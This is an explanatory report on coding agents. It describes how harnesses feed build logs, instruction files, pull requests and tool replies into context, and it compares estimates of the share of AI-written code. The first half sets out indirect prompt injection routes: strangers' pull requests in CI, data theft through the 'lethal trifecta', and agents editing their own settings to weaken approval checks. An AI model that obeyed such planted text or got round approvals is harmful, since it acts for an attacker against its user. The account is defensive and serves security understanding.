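# Coding agents, the share of code written by AI, and the risk when agents treat build logs and files as instructions

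## How a coding agent takes in text, and when it treats text as instructions

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, run commands and edit code over many steps to complete a task. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI all work this way. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out largely by running the commands the developer would otherwise run.

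Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, divide coding assistants into three generations: code completion from 2020, chat assistants from 2022 and agents since 2024. A completion tool suggests the next few lines based on the code around the cursor. It runs nothing, and the developer accepts or ignores each suggestion. An agent reads more widely and can start other programs through a shell, or command line. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a developer who starts Claude Code in a folder gives it access to the project's files, the recent history of changes and any command the developer could run. On many machines, that includes commands that use the developer's stored passwords and access keys.

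This report covers how much of the world's code now comes from coding agents, and what goes wrong when an agent mistakes a stranger's text for a request from its user. To explain the second, we start with how text reaches the agent.

### One failing test, step by step

For example, an online shop's test checks that a 10% discount on a 19.99 item gives a price of 17.99. The test fails, and a developer asks the agent to fix it.

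Before the model receives that request, the program around the model (the harness) assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. The harness combines the developer's one-line request with a system prompt from the agent's maker, descriptions of the available tools, and the project instruction file. This file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, holds standing guidance for the repository, like which test command to use or how to name things. Claude Code also loads notes that it saved in earlier sessions, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes.

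The model then produces text that names a tool and gives its arguments, in this case the shell and the command that starts the tests. The harness, not the model, runs the command, appends the result to the conversation, and calls the model again on the longer text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes the same cycle, which repeats until the model produces a message that ends its turn.

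The test command returns a build log, the text that compilers, test runners and package managers print while they build and test software. The useful line, among a few hundred, shows that the test expected 17.99 and got 17.991, and gives the file and line number. The agent searches for the discount function, reads the file that holds it and perhaps two others that call it, adds a step that rounds to whole cents, and runs the tests again. It reports back if the second log shows that everything passed, and repeats the process if the rounding broke a different test. Anthropic gives nearly the same sequence for the request "fix the failing tests", and a longer task can chain dozens of such actions.

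A developer doesn't have to watch a coding agent work. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before each file edit and shell command. But in recent versions, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode by default, where a classifier (a second automatic check) reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the developer. The harness saves a copy of each file before the agent edits it, so the developer can undo edits, but not a command's effects on a database or remote server.

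### Who can write each text

The developer in this example wrote one line of the context. Other people wrote nearly all the rest, including some the developer has never heard of.

| Text in the context | How it gets there | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The harness loads it at the start | The agent's maker, or the company that deploys the agent |
| Request | The developer types it | The user, and the author of anything the user pastes in |
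| Project instruction file | The harness loads it at the start | Maintainers; contributors whose changes they accept; in some automated workflows, a stranger with an account |
| Source files and comments | The agent opens them | Maintainers, past contributors, authors of code that the project has copied in |
| A dependency's code and documentation | The agent opens them to see how a library works | The author of the dependency |
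| Build log and test output | The agent runs a command | The project's developers; authors of the compiler, the test runner and every dependency that prints something; whoever supplied the data that the tests print |
| Issues, pull requests and their comments | The agent fetches them, or a workflow inserts them | Any stranger with an account |
| Replies from an outside service | The agent calls the service | The operator of the service, and often its users |
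| Web pages | The agent searches or follows a link | Anyone who publishes a page |

The build log is misleading because it seems to come from the developer's own machine, which only collects it. A modest project can pull in hundreds of dependencies, which are packages of other people's code, such as the Java test library jqwik. Each package's author chooses what it prints when it runs. The developer may have picked a library years ago and not looked at its output since. If a test calls a live service, that service's error message is also recorded in the log.

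Agents now take in more text from outside services through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for an agent to call such services and receive their data. Maloyan and Namiot list three things a service can offer through MCP: data, ready-made prompts, and tools, which are functions the agent can call. A team might connect its issue tracker and error monitor so that the agent can look up a failure without waiting for someone to paste it in. The replies then contain whatever users of those services have typed into them. Each tool's description is also text, supplied by whoever runs the service. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that wider tool access and more outside data sources extend the attack surface well beyond any single user's prompt.

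Continuous integration (CI) can run a coding agent with no developer present. A CI workflow is an automated job that builds, tests or reviews code in response to an event in a repository, such as a new pull request (a proposed change). Traditional workflows run a fixed script, while newer ones start an agent that reads and comments on the proposed change or sorts incoming issues. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) searched public code on GitHub in September 2026 and found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's ready-made action, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's. Some of these workflows may rarely run or may need a maintainer's approval first.

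An agent in such a job typically has an access token for the repository and a shell on the machine that runs the job, and it can post comments that every contributor can read. If no maintainer has to approve the run, a stranger who opens a pull request both starts the agent and supplies the text it reads, which can include the project instruction file. Isbarov and colleagues explain that the job may fetch the stranger's version of the repository, and the agent's program then loads the instruction file in it as guidance from the project's owners, though no owner has accepted the change.

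### Instructions and data in one stream

A person can usually tell a colleague's request from an error message by looking at where it came from. A model has less evidence of where text came from. The harness labels each message with a role, such as system, user or tool, but the model takes in the labels and contents as one sequence of tokens, which are words and pieces of words. The software developer Simon Willison writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that everything "gets glued together" and that models can't reliably rank instructions by where they came from.

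Databases once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type a database command into a form field meant for a name, and a careless program would run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this attack, called SQL injection, by sending the command and the name through separate channels, so that the database never runs the name. An ordinary language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Training can teach it to give less weight to text under a tool label, but the label is just one of thousands of pieces of input.

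Willison coined the term prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases. In the indirect form, an attacker puts instructions into content that a model will read, so that the model acts for the attacker and not for its user. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to trick the model into saying something it shouldn't. He complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's vendor. The victim of indirect injection is the user, who may only have asked for a bug fix.

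If the agent treated everything that comes back from a command as inert, it couldn't fix the discount, because the number 17.991, the file name and the line appear only in the log. Ordinary developer tools also routinely print advice in the imperative. Git suggests the command that would connect a new branch to the server, compilers propose a corrected line, and package managers recommend an upgrade. A useful agent follows much of this advice, since the user wants the build to work. So even if the agent could cleanly distinguish text that reports a fault from text that orders an action, that would not determine which lines it should act on.

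### The stated rule, and why it is no guarantee

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by the authority of their source. OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, followed by system messages, the developers who build on its models, users, and default guidelines that context can override. Tool output ranks below all of these, at a level labelled "No Authority". The model must treat an instruction inside tool output as information, unless someone with authority has delegated some of that authority to the output.

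Users often implicitly delegate authority to the files a coding agent reads. OpenAI accepts that a user who asks for a new feature implicitly wants the agent to follow AGENTS and README files and relevant code comments. More generally, it asks the model to use judgment about instructions that arrive through tools. The model should ignore those that clearly have nothing to do with the task and follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user. Otherwise it should make its best guess and flag the assumption in its final answer.

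The agent should also consider how much control the user is likely to have over the text. OpenAI ranks an AGENTS.md file in the current directory above a stray text file in a downloads folder, and gives a random web page no trust. A build log is hard to place on that ranking because the user wanted the command to run, but has little control over what every package prints and will probably never read most of it.

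Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* names three "principals" whose interests the model has to weigh: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and end users. The author of a software library is not a principal. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict decision procedures, and acknowledges that this makes the model somewhat less predictable.

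Both companies acknowledge that these documents describe intentions. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a target, usually up to three months ahead of what current models do, and gives four reasons for the gap. Training can lag behind a new version of the text. It can teach the wrong behaviour by accident. It can't cover every situation that arises in use. And a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that don't carry over to new cases. The last two reasons matter most here, because build logs vary widely and an attacker can write one that did not appear in training.

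Training does help. OpenAI reports that practice on conflicts between more and less trusted instructions makes models more robust to injections in tool output, and Isbarov and colleagues describe the best models as increasingly resistant to orders placed in the text of a pull request. Willison's remarks on reliability date from June 2025, before much of that work, but his point about filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks still applies. That rate is too low for web security because an attacker can reword the text and try again, and the same model may respond differently to the same words on another day. A file permission doesn't depend on the model's response, so if the operating system denies the agent's account access to a folder, text in a log can't grant it.

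### The lethal trifecta

How much damage follows from a lapse depends on what the agent can reach. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for one kind of damage, the theft of data. It has three conditions:

- the agent has access to private data;
- it takes in untrusted content, meaning text that an attacker could have written;
- it has some way to send data out.

An agent that meets all three conditions can read a stranger's instruction, collect a secret and send it out. The theft fails if any one condition is missing.

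The agent that fixed the discount could easily meet all three conditions. The shop's source code is private, and a nearby configuration file may contain access keys. The log contains text from outside authors. The shell can make a web request or push code to a server. Willison points to GitHub's MCP server as a single tool that combined all three. It could read issues that anyone may file, read private repositories, and open pull requests that the attacker could then see.

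A coding agent with no route to the outside can still delete files, or write a back door into code that the developer later ships, so the trifecta is not always "the precondition for prompt injection attacks", as Isbarov and colleagues call it. Willison makes much the same point in *The Summer of Johann* (2025), about a series of flaws that the researcher Johann Rehberger published that August. He writes that the ability to run arbitrary commands, a key feature of most coding agents, becomes a huge problem once injected text can trigger it. Some of the agents with these flaws could edit their own settings, which weakens the usual safeguard of asking a person to approve each step.

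A coding agent can't easily give up any of the three conditions either. It needs the source code, which is often private, and the log, and it often needs the network to install packages. Willison found that when researchers reported thefts of this kind in finished products, vendors mostly closed the particular route by which the data had left. The model went on reading the same untrusted text.

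## The share of AI-written code measured in public repositories

Only the developer and the agent's maker can watch a coding agent at work. Everyone else sees what developers publish, mostly on GitHub. Each commit there (a saved set of changes to a project) includes an author's name, a date, a message and the changed lines, but it doesn't have to show whether a person or a model wrote those lines.

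Researchers measure AI use in public repositories in two ways. Some train a classifier, a program that guesses from the code itself whether a model wrote it, and use it to estimate the share of AI-written code. Others count agent traces, visible signs that an agent took part, such as a co-author line in a commit or an agent's configuration file. These counts give a share of projects, commits or pull requests, which is easy to mistake for a share of code.

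### Judging from the code itself

The most quoted figure comes from *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which estimated that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions in the United States. A function is a named block of code that does one job, like the discount calculation in the failing test above. The team gathered over 30 million commits by 160,097 developers from between 2019 and 2024. These covered the open-source Python work of 100,097 American GitHub users, plus random samples of 2,000 developers a year from each of China, France, Germany, India and Russia.

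The team trained the classifier on functions known to be written by humans or by AI. The human examples were functions from 2018, before capable models existed, plus some later ones from public test collections. To create the AI examples, one language model described each human function in English, and a second model wrote a new function from the description. The two functions in each pair do roughly the same job, so the classifier has to learn to distinguish them by how the code is written rather than what it does.

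The preprint of the study, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues' *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), describes a dataset of about 4,000 human-written functions, plus code generated by GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. The team started with GraphCodeBERT, an existing model that represents code by its words, comments and the way data moves between variables. They trained it on 80% of the examples and tested it on the other 20%.

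The published classifier had a ROC AUC of 0.96 on the test examples. This means that it scores a random AI-written function as more likely to be AI-written than a random human-written one about 96% of the time. Daniotti and colleagues also report an average true-positive rate of 0.95.

Even a good classifier's flags don't add up to the right share, because it misses some AI code and wrongly flags some human code. The preprint corrects for both:

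estimated AI share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

As a hypothetical example, suppose the classifier flags 95% of AI-written functions, 10% of human-written ones, and 35% of all functions written in one month. The estimated AI share for that month is (0.35 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or about 29%.

The correction works only if the classifier's error rates on real code match those on the test set. Suppose the true share is 29%, but developers have moved to a newer model whose style is harder to recognize, so the classifier catches only 80% of its code. The classifier then flags about 30% of functions, and the formula returns 24%, underestimating the share. Daniotti and colleagues tested the classifier on code from models released after their data ended and on code from real chatbot conversations. It still worked, with somewhat lower accuracy,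 and retraining on newer code improved it.

The estimate can also be too high. If people pick up habits from the AI code they read, or adopt tools that tidy code into a uniform style, the classifier may flag more human-written functions as AI-written. In the made-up example, a rise in false positives from 10% to 15% would produce an estimate of 33% when the true share is 29%. The preprint's estimate for 2020 is about zero, so changes in human style between 2018 and 2020 didn't inflate the estimate, but this doesn't rule out an effect from later changes.

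### When AI wrote 29%

The 29% figure is for the end of 2024, though news reports have dated it anywhere from then to the end of 2025. The data stop in December 2024, and the paper's results section gives the date as "by the end of 2024". The confusion probably comes from the abstract, which uses the word "Currently", because *Science* didn't put the paper online until 22 January 2026. The team submitted it in June 2025, and the preprint from that month gave 30.1% for December 2024. Frank Neffke, one of the researchers, says in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* that the American share rose from around 5% in 2022 to nearly 30% in the last quarter of 2024.

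Claude Code launched only in February 2025, so the 29% figure mostly measures the use of completion tools and chat assistants and provides little evidence about agents.

Other countries were behind the United States but catching up. Daniotti and colleagues estimate that AI wrote 23% to 24% of the code in Germany and France at the end of 2024 and 20% in India, and they describe Russia and China as late adopters. The preprint's estimates were 15.4% for Russia and 11.7% for China. The Chinese figure is less reliable than the others because many Chinese programmers also publish on Gitee, a rival to GitHub. Within the United States, developers new to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced for 27%.

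The study also tested whether developers produced more when they used more AI. It compared each developer with the same developer at other times, while allowing for trends that affected everyone. Going from no AI use to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits per quarter. Experienced developers accounted for all of the gain (6.2% for them), while the effect for early-career developers was not statistically significant. Because this was not an experiment, other factors could explain the association. For example, a developer who starts an exciting new project might both commit more and use AI more often. Noise in the measured AI use also tends to shrink the estimated effect, so the true association may be larger. Commit counts don't measure quality, which the team leaves to future work.

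The classifier covers only public code written in Python, which makes up about 17% of code on GitHub by the team's chosen estimate. According to the preprint, it also covers only functions in which a commit changed more than 80% of the lines, so a two-line bug fix in an old function doesn't count, whether a person or an AI wrote it. I see no reason to expect any of these exclusions to bias the figure consistently in one direction.

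### Counting the traces agents leave

Coding agents are easier to detect than completion tools because many of them leave identifying marks in their work. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for these marks and estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026. They also counted a few narrower tools, such as the code reviewer CodeRabbit, but most of what they found came from full agents.

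The researchers used 196 rules to detect 63 tools. File-level rules match files that configure or instruct an agent, such as CLAUDE.md. They also check .gitignore, a list of files to keep out of the published repository, because a project that lists CLAUDE.md there probably has one on a developer's machine. Commit-level rules match commits that name an agent as author or co-author. The researchers also counted a commit as AI-assisted if it came from a pull request with an agent's label, or from a branch (a parallel line of work) whose name follows an agent's pattern.

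The two kinds of sign overlap less than one might expect. The figures in the right-hand column below come from subtracting counts reported by Robbes and colleagues.

| | Agent-marked commits | No agent-marked commits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent files, or mention of them in .gitignore | 9,440 | 6,027 |
| No sign of agent files | 12,951 | 99,600 |

The three cells with any sign of agent use add up to 28,418 projects, or 22.20%. The higher estimate also tries to count the projects that use agents among the 99,600 with no sign. Of the projects with agent files, 61.03% also had marked commits. If the same proportion holds for projects that use agents but have no agent files, the 12,951 found through marked commits alone are only 61.03% of the real number, which would be about 21,220. That brings the total to 36,687 projects, or 28.66%.

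Biologists use the same arithmetic to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked. The method assumes that the two catches are independent, but the two signs of agent use probably aren't. A developer who keeps agent files out of a repository may well also switch off the co-author line, and the more developers do both, the more projects use agents without showing either sign. The true share could then be above the "high estimate" of 28.66%, which Robbes and colleagues themselves call "a very rough approximation".

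False alarms are a smaller problem. Two team members checked about 400 flagged items of each kind by hand. They found 8 mistakes among the commits (2%), 1 among the 398 pull requests and none among the files, though 15 files were borderline.

The choice of projects matters more. Each one needed at least 10 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and some recent activity. The team drew up its list in August 2025, so it excluded projects started after that. Agent files were more common in newer projects, appearing in 26.37% of the youngest tenth of the sample and 7.96% of the oldest tenth. Leaving out the newest projects therefore probably makes the figure too low for active software as a whole. The study gives no estimate for the millions of small personal repositories below the thresholds.

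### Why a share of projects is not a share of code

A project counts as an adopter whether an agent helped with one commit in five hundred or wrote nearly everything. Robbes and colleagues examined 12,027 projects that had signs of agent files and at least ten commits since adoption. About 27% had no commits marked as involving an agent. The agent's share of commits was under 1% in 9% of projects, between 1% and 5% in 23%, between 5% and 20% in 24%, and more than 20% in 18%. Even among these projects, which openly prepare for agents, most showed signs of an agent in fewer than one commit in five.

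These shares are also too low because some agents don't sign their commits, users can turn signing off, and some people let the agent edit but make the commit themselves. But many projects squash a pull request, merging all its commits into one, and the research team raises the shares by counting the whole squashed commit as AI-assisted even if a person did part of the work. Robbes and colleagues found that agent-assisted commits were larger than human ones, so a share of commits would understate the agents' share of changed lines.

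The share of projects that use coding agents is arguably more useful for assessing the security risk than the share of code written by AI, because an agent can read a hostile log in a single run, even if it writes little of the project.

A later count suggests that agent files have become common in well-known software. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 active repositories with at least 1,000 stars on 16 October 2026. He found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the top folder of 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 most starred. Eight months earlier, Robbes and colleagues had found visible agent files of any kind in 10.05% of their projects. Part of the difference must be growth, but part comes from Zarzycki's projects being more popular, since his figures rise with every step in popularity.

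Zarzycki's census also shows that some projects deliberately remove evidence of AI use. Among repositories whose instruction files set rules for commit messages, 7.5% forbid the agent to credit itself. Counted by file, such bans are about twice as common as rules that require a credit (7.4% against 3.5%). A Claude model classified these rules and nobody corrected its labels, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. A project that tells its agent not to sign commits has presumably used one, but a count of signed commits will miss that use. Among repositories with rules for pull requests, 5.8% require disclosure of AI use and 1.9% forbid it.

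### Counting commits and pull requests

Counting marked commits or pull requests comes closer to measuring the amount of work, but the count depends heavily on which marks one looks for. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched World of Code, an archive of more than 180 million repositories, and sorted agents by the trace they leave. Some agents commit under their own account, some add a line to the commit message or a suffix to the developer's name, and others leave almost nothing except a configuration file. In the December 2024 snapshot, 28,909 projects had a configuration file for Cursor, but the search found no Cursor commits.

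Their most extreme example is Claude Code. By October 2025, the archive held 850,157 commits marked as Claude Code's, but only 28,154 of them (3.3%) were made under Anthropic's bot address. The rest named a person as the author and credited Claude in the commit message. A study that counted only commits from agent accounts would have underestimated Claude Code's commits by a factor of 30, even before accounting for unmarked commits.

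Pull requests show a different mix of agents than commits do. Khosravani and Mockus compared their results with AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests by agents. OpenAI's Codex had the most pull requests in AIDev but only 843 marked commits in the October 2025 archive. Counting only pull requests would miss 79% of the projects in which they found Claude Code commits, and counting only commits would miss practically every Codex project.

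An archive may also be missing recent commits. The Claude Code total in the April 2026 snapshot is 886,122, only 4% more than six months earlier, and the number of projects is unchanged at 17,295. Perhaps the archive had not yet collected most of the newer commits, or Khosravani and Mockus carried over the older project count. They treat their totals as lower bounds, and I would not use them to determine when the use of agents grew.

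The newest figures come from Amplifying, which updates its public index of coding agents daily. The December edition of its *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) reports that 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests carried an agent's mark, and that 16.9% carried Claude Code's. A separate count of all public pull requests created on one day found Claude's mark on 17.5%.

With 1,990 pull requests, chance alone would move the 17.8% result by less than two percentage points either way. The timing of the samples is a bigger concern. According to Amplifying's *Methodology*, each sample takes the 1,000 most recent pull requests at the time, and the result pools only two such samples, the later one from Sunday 29 November. Pull requests made on a Sunday may differ from those made on a weekday. The one-day count helps because it covers a full day and gives a similar share, but it relies on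 the same Claude mark, so any fault in that signal would affect both.

The same edition also reports that 30.1% of public pull requests across 32 programming languages carried an agent's mark in October 2026. Amplifying doesn't reconcile this with the much lower figure of 17.8%. The two figures cover different periods and different sets of pull requests, since the October count leaves out repositories in languages outside those 32. Amplifying also says that counts relying on agents declaring themselves can swing by 30% to 40% between runs. I think that between a sixth and a third of new public pull requests carried an agent's mark in the autumn of 2026, and that the data don't support a more exact estimate.

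The October figures also vary a lot by language. Agents had marked 42.6% of pull requests in Swift, used mostly for Apple software, but only 16.3% in Vue, used for web pages. Although these are shares of pull requests rather than of code, they are a good reason not to apply a Python estimate to other languages.

Amplifying's totals are less useful than its percentages. Its index attributes 225.8 million commits and pull requests to agents up to the end of November, compared with 136.1 million in the August edition. These totals combine activity that isn't comparable, since Replit's agent makes a commit after every prompt, while the index counts only pull requests for Codex. Claude Code makes up 83% of the total, partly because it signs its work by default. Twelve of the 34 agents that Amplifying follows, including Windsurf and Gemini CLI, leave no mark that the index can count.

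Some of the numbers also conflict. The December edition gives Claude Code 1.9 million marked pull requests in a single week, but only 4.2 million "agent-opened" ones over its whole history. Both can be true only if the two counts define a Claude pull request differently. The same edition describes Google's agent Jules as growing rapidly, but gives it 9 pull requests in the latest week. The page inserts new numbers into older text, which would explain the mismatch, and a fall from thousands to 9 looks more like a broken detector than a real drop in use. If so, the total for that week is too low. Outsiders can't easily check, because Amplifying keeps its exact search queries private.

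Amplifying calls every one of its counts a floor, which is mostly fair because the counts miss private repositories, a squash merge can delete the co-author line, and teams can turn off signing. But they are a floor only for pull requests in which an agent took part. A mark doesn't show how much of the change the agent wrote, and a developer may have rewritten half of it before publishing. The 17.8% is also a share of proposed changes, including ones that a project later rejects.

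Amplifying also examined 268 merged agent pull requests from July and August 2026, all in repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars. A person other than the author had reviewed 44% of them on GitHub. The sample is small, and for some of the other 56%, the developer who opened the pull request may have read every line first, which GitHub doesn't record.

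## The share of AI-written code that companies and developers report

Much commercial software sits in private repositories, where outsiders can't run a classifier or count agent traces. The only figures for that code come from companies' own reports and from surveys of developers. These figures are far higher than the 29% that the classifier study found for American Python code, partly because they are more recent and partly because they count different things.

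### What companies count

Anthropic gives the clearest definition of the share it reports. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. The figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic's records attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because those records have gaps and because ordinary programs, not people, generated some of the remaining lines.

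Anthropic's leaders give a higher public estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, quotes the finance chief, Krishna Rao, as saying "90%-plus". In January 2026, a spokesperson gave Fortune (2026) a company-wide range of 70% to 90%, while Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said that AI wrote all of his code. These statements can all be true because they cover different people, dates and kinds of code.

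Anthropic's output figures allow a rough check of Claude's share. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If up to 20% of that code isn't attributed to Claude, that portion alone is up to 1.6 times everything a typical engineer merged in 2024. Engineers seem unlikely to type more now than they did then, so Claude's true share is probably above 80%. Such a high share doesn't require people to write less, since an engineer who typed as much as in 2024 and let Claude write the rest would reach 87.5%.

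Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, Fortune (2024) reported. In April 2026, Pichai's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) put the share at 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn. He called this code "AI-generated and approved by engineers" but didn't say whether Google measures lines, characters or whole changes, or whether accepting a suggestion for half a line counts. Six months later, EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still gave the 75% figure.

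Other companies' statements are even vaguer. Thubron collected several in the spring of 2026, including AI-written shares of at least 65% of new code at Snap, 60% at Airbnb, around 50% at Robinhood and 35% at the streaming company Fubo. The financial company Chime said its share rose from 29% to 84% in four months, but it counted "AI-assisted" code, which could include code that a person mostly wrote. Microsoft's often-quoted figure of 20% to 30% is from April 2025 and covered only some projects.

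No outsider has published a check of Anthropic's or Google's figure, and both companies sell AI coding tools. Some companies also set targets, which give employees a reason to count more code as AI-written. Meta, for example, expected 65% of engineers in some teams to write more than 75% of their committed code with AI in the first half of 2026, according to internal documents that Jacobs cites in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*.

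An unnamed, mid-sized business-software company that paid for AI tools without limits let outside researchers analyse its records for *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). By April 2026, about 90% of its pull requests carried its label for AI-written work, but the researchers couldn't see how it decided which pull requests to label.

### What developers report

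DX, a company that measures software teams' productivity, asks developers each quarter how much of their merged code AI wrote. It counts code that AI generated and nobody substantially rewrote. In *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, Reock (2026) reported an average of 27.4% at more than 500 organisations in the first quarter of 2026, up from 22% the quarter before. The average among developers who used AI daily was 30.8%.

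The familiar figure of "about 30%" comes from that survey, but it is out of date. DX's *The State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) gives 52% for the second quarter. It gives 34% for the first quarter, while another DX publication gives 27.4% for the same quarter. A different mix of companies might explain that gap. The rise to 52% is too large to dismiss as a change in the mix, though its exact size is uncertain.

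JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 about the code they had produced for work in the previous month. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that, on average, agents fully wrote about 47% of this code, while developers wrote 38% with some AI assistance and 27% without any.

These averages add up to 112%. Respondents chose a range for each kind of code, such as 21% to 40%, and JetBrains used the midpoint. It discarded a set of answers as unrealistic only if the low ends of the ranges added up to more than 150% or the high ends to less than 80%. Scaling the averages to add up to 100% gives about 42% by agents, 34% with assistance and 24% by hand.

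The share also varied widely around the average. About 22% of developers said agents wrote more than 80% of their code, and one in five said they wrote no code without AI. In China, Japan and South Korea, 32% to 35% of developers reported a share above 80%, compared with about 16% in Europe and the UK.

Developers know which AI tools they used, including tools that leave no mark in a repository, but their estimates of how much code AI wrote may still be inaccurate. Few people count lines, and a developer who reworked an agent's draft has to decide whose code it is. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) warns that developers may overlook code from fully autonomous agents, or exaggerate when they think their employer rewards AI use. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, found in an earlier study that developers' estimates of how much AI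 speeds them up can be quite unreliable. Speed is a different question from who wrote the code, but both estimates rely on developers' impressions.

A survey that repeats its question can still show a trend if the errors in its answers stay roughly constant, and it can show differences between groups that err in similar ways. It is weaker evidence for the exact share of code written by AI.

### One month's code under each method

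The methods can produce very different shares for the same code. In an invented example, a team of four developers merges 1,000 lines into one repository in a month. "Completed" lines are suggestions that a developer accepted from a completion tool.

| Developer | Typed | Completed | Agent, with trace | Agent, no trace | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Ben | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
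| Chloe | 60 | 0 | 0 | 240 | 6 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 500 | 240 | 20 |

We assume that everyone answers surveys truthfully, that all functions are the same length, that each was written entirely by a person or entirely by AI, and that the classifier's corrected estimate is exactly right.

| Method | Calculation | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| Company counts lines from any AI tool | 800 of 1,000 | 80% |
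| Company counts lines from agents | 740 of 1,000 | 74% |
| Company counts only lines with an agent's trace | 500 of 1,000 | 50% |
| Classifier estimates AI-written functions | 800 of 1,000 lines | 80% |
| Survey asks about any AI-written code | average of 20%, 40%, 80% and 100% | 60% |
| Survey asks about agent-written code | average of 0%, 0%, 80% and 100% | 45% |
| Company labels pull requests with agent code | 10 of 20 | 50% |
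| Outsider counts pull requests with an agent's trace | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Outsider counts projects with any agent trace | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The survey result is 60% rather than 80% because Dan merged half the code but gave only one of the four answers. DX also averages developers' answers, so its 52% understates the share of lines written by AI if heavy AI users merge more code than their colleagues. The outsider counting pull requests gets only 20% because Chloe's agent leaves no trace and Dan's 500 lines are in only four pull requests.

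The reported share can also depend on how a survey question is worded. If Ben is asked what share of his code he wrote "with some AI assistance", he could reasonably say 40%, counting only the lines he accepted from the completion tool, or 100%, because the tool was on the whole time.

The real figures differ in all these ways, and in whose code they cover.

| Figure | Unit | Population | Date | Source |
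|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | Python functions | American GitHub users | End of 2024 | Daniotti and colleagues' classifier |
| 22% to 29% | Projects with agent use | Established GitHub projects | February 2026 | Robbes and colleagues' trace count and estimate |
| 17.8% | New pull requests with an agent's mark | Public GitHub repositories | November 2026 | Amplifying's trace count |
| Over 80% | Lines merged to production | Anthropic | May 2026 | Anthropic |
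| Over 25%, 50%, 75% | "New code", unit not stated | Google | October 2024, autumn 2025, April 2026 | Pichai and, for 2024, Fortune |
| About 90% | Pull requests with the company's AI label | One mid-sized software company | April 2026 | He and colleagues |
| 52% | Merged code, by developers' estimates | Over 500 organisations | April to June 2026 | DX |
| 47% | Last month's work code, fully agent-written, by developers' estimates | Over 15,000 professional developers | May to July 2026 | JetBrains |

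Professional developers put the AI-written share of their code at roughly half in mid-2026, and the companies most committed to AI report 75% to 90%. Studies that count visible traces of AI use give far lower figures, even for organisations that work on AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traceable AI use in only 17% of pull requests in the repositories of 224 such organisations by the end of its study period. Unless these organisations use AI much less than other companies report using it, most of their AI-written code leaves no visible trace.

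### What the share says about exposure

A bigger share of AI-written code sounds like a bigger security risk. The link is loose, as a simple product shows:

expected harmful runs = agent runs × fraction that read text an attacker can write × chance that the agent obeys an instruction planted there

This is an upper limit, because it assumes an attacker has planted an instruction in every such text. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 runs a week, 30% of those runs involve reading text an attacker can write, and an agent obeys a planted instruction 2% of the time. That gives up to six harmful runs a week. If only 1% of those texts contain an attack, the company should expect about three harmful runs a year.

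The product counts harmful runs but not the damage each one does, which depends on the agent's privileges.

The share of AI-written code helps estimate only the number of agent runs, and it can mislead even about that. A completion tool adds to the share without running anything, while an agent that reviews pull requests or explains a failed build may write no code. The share also can't exceed 100%, but the number of runs can keep growing. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times. Spending doesn't measure the number of runs either, since one long run can cost as much as many short ones, but an agent has more chances to read a stranger's text during a longer run.

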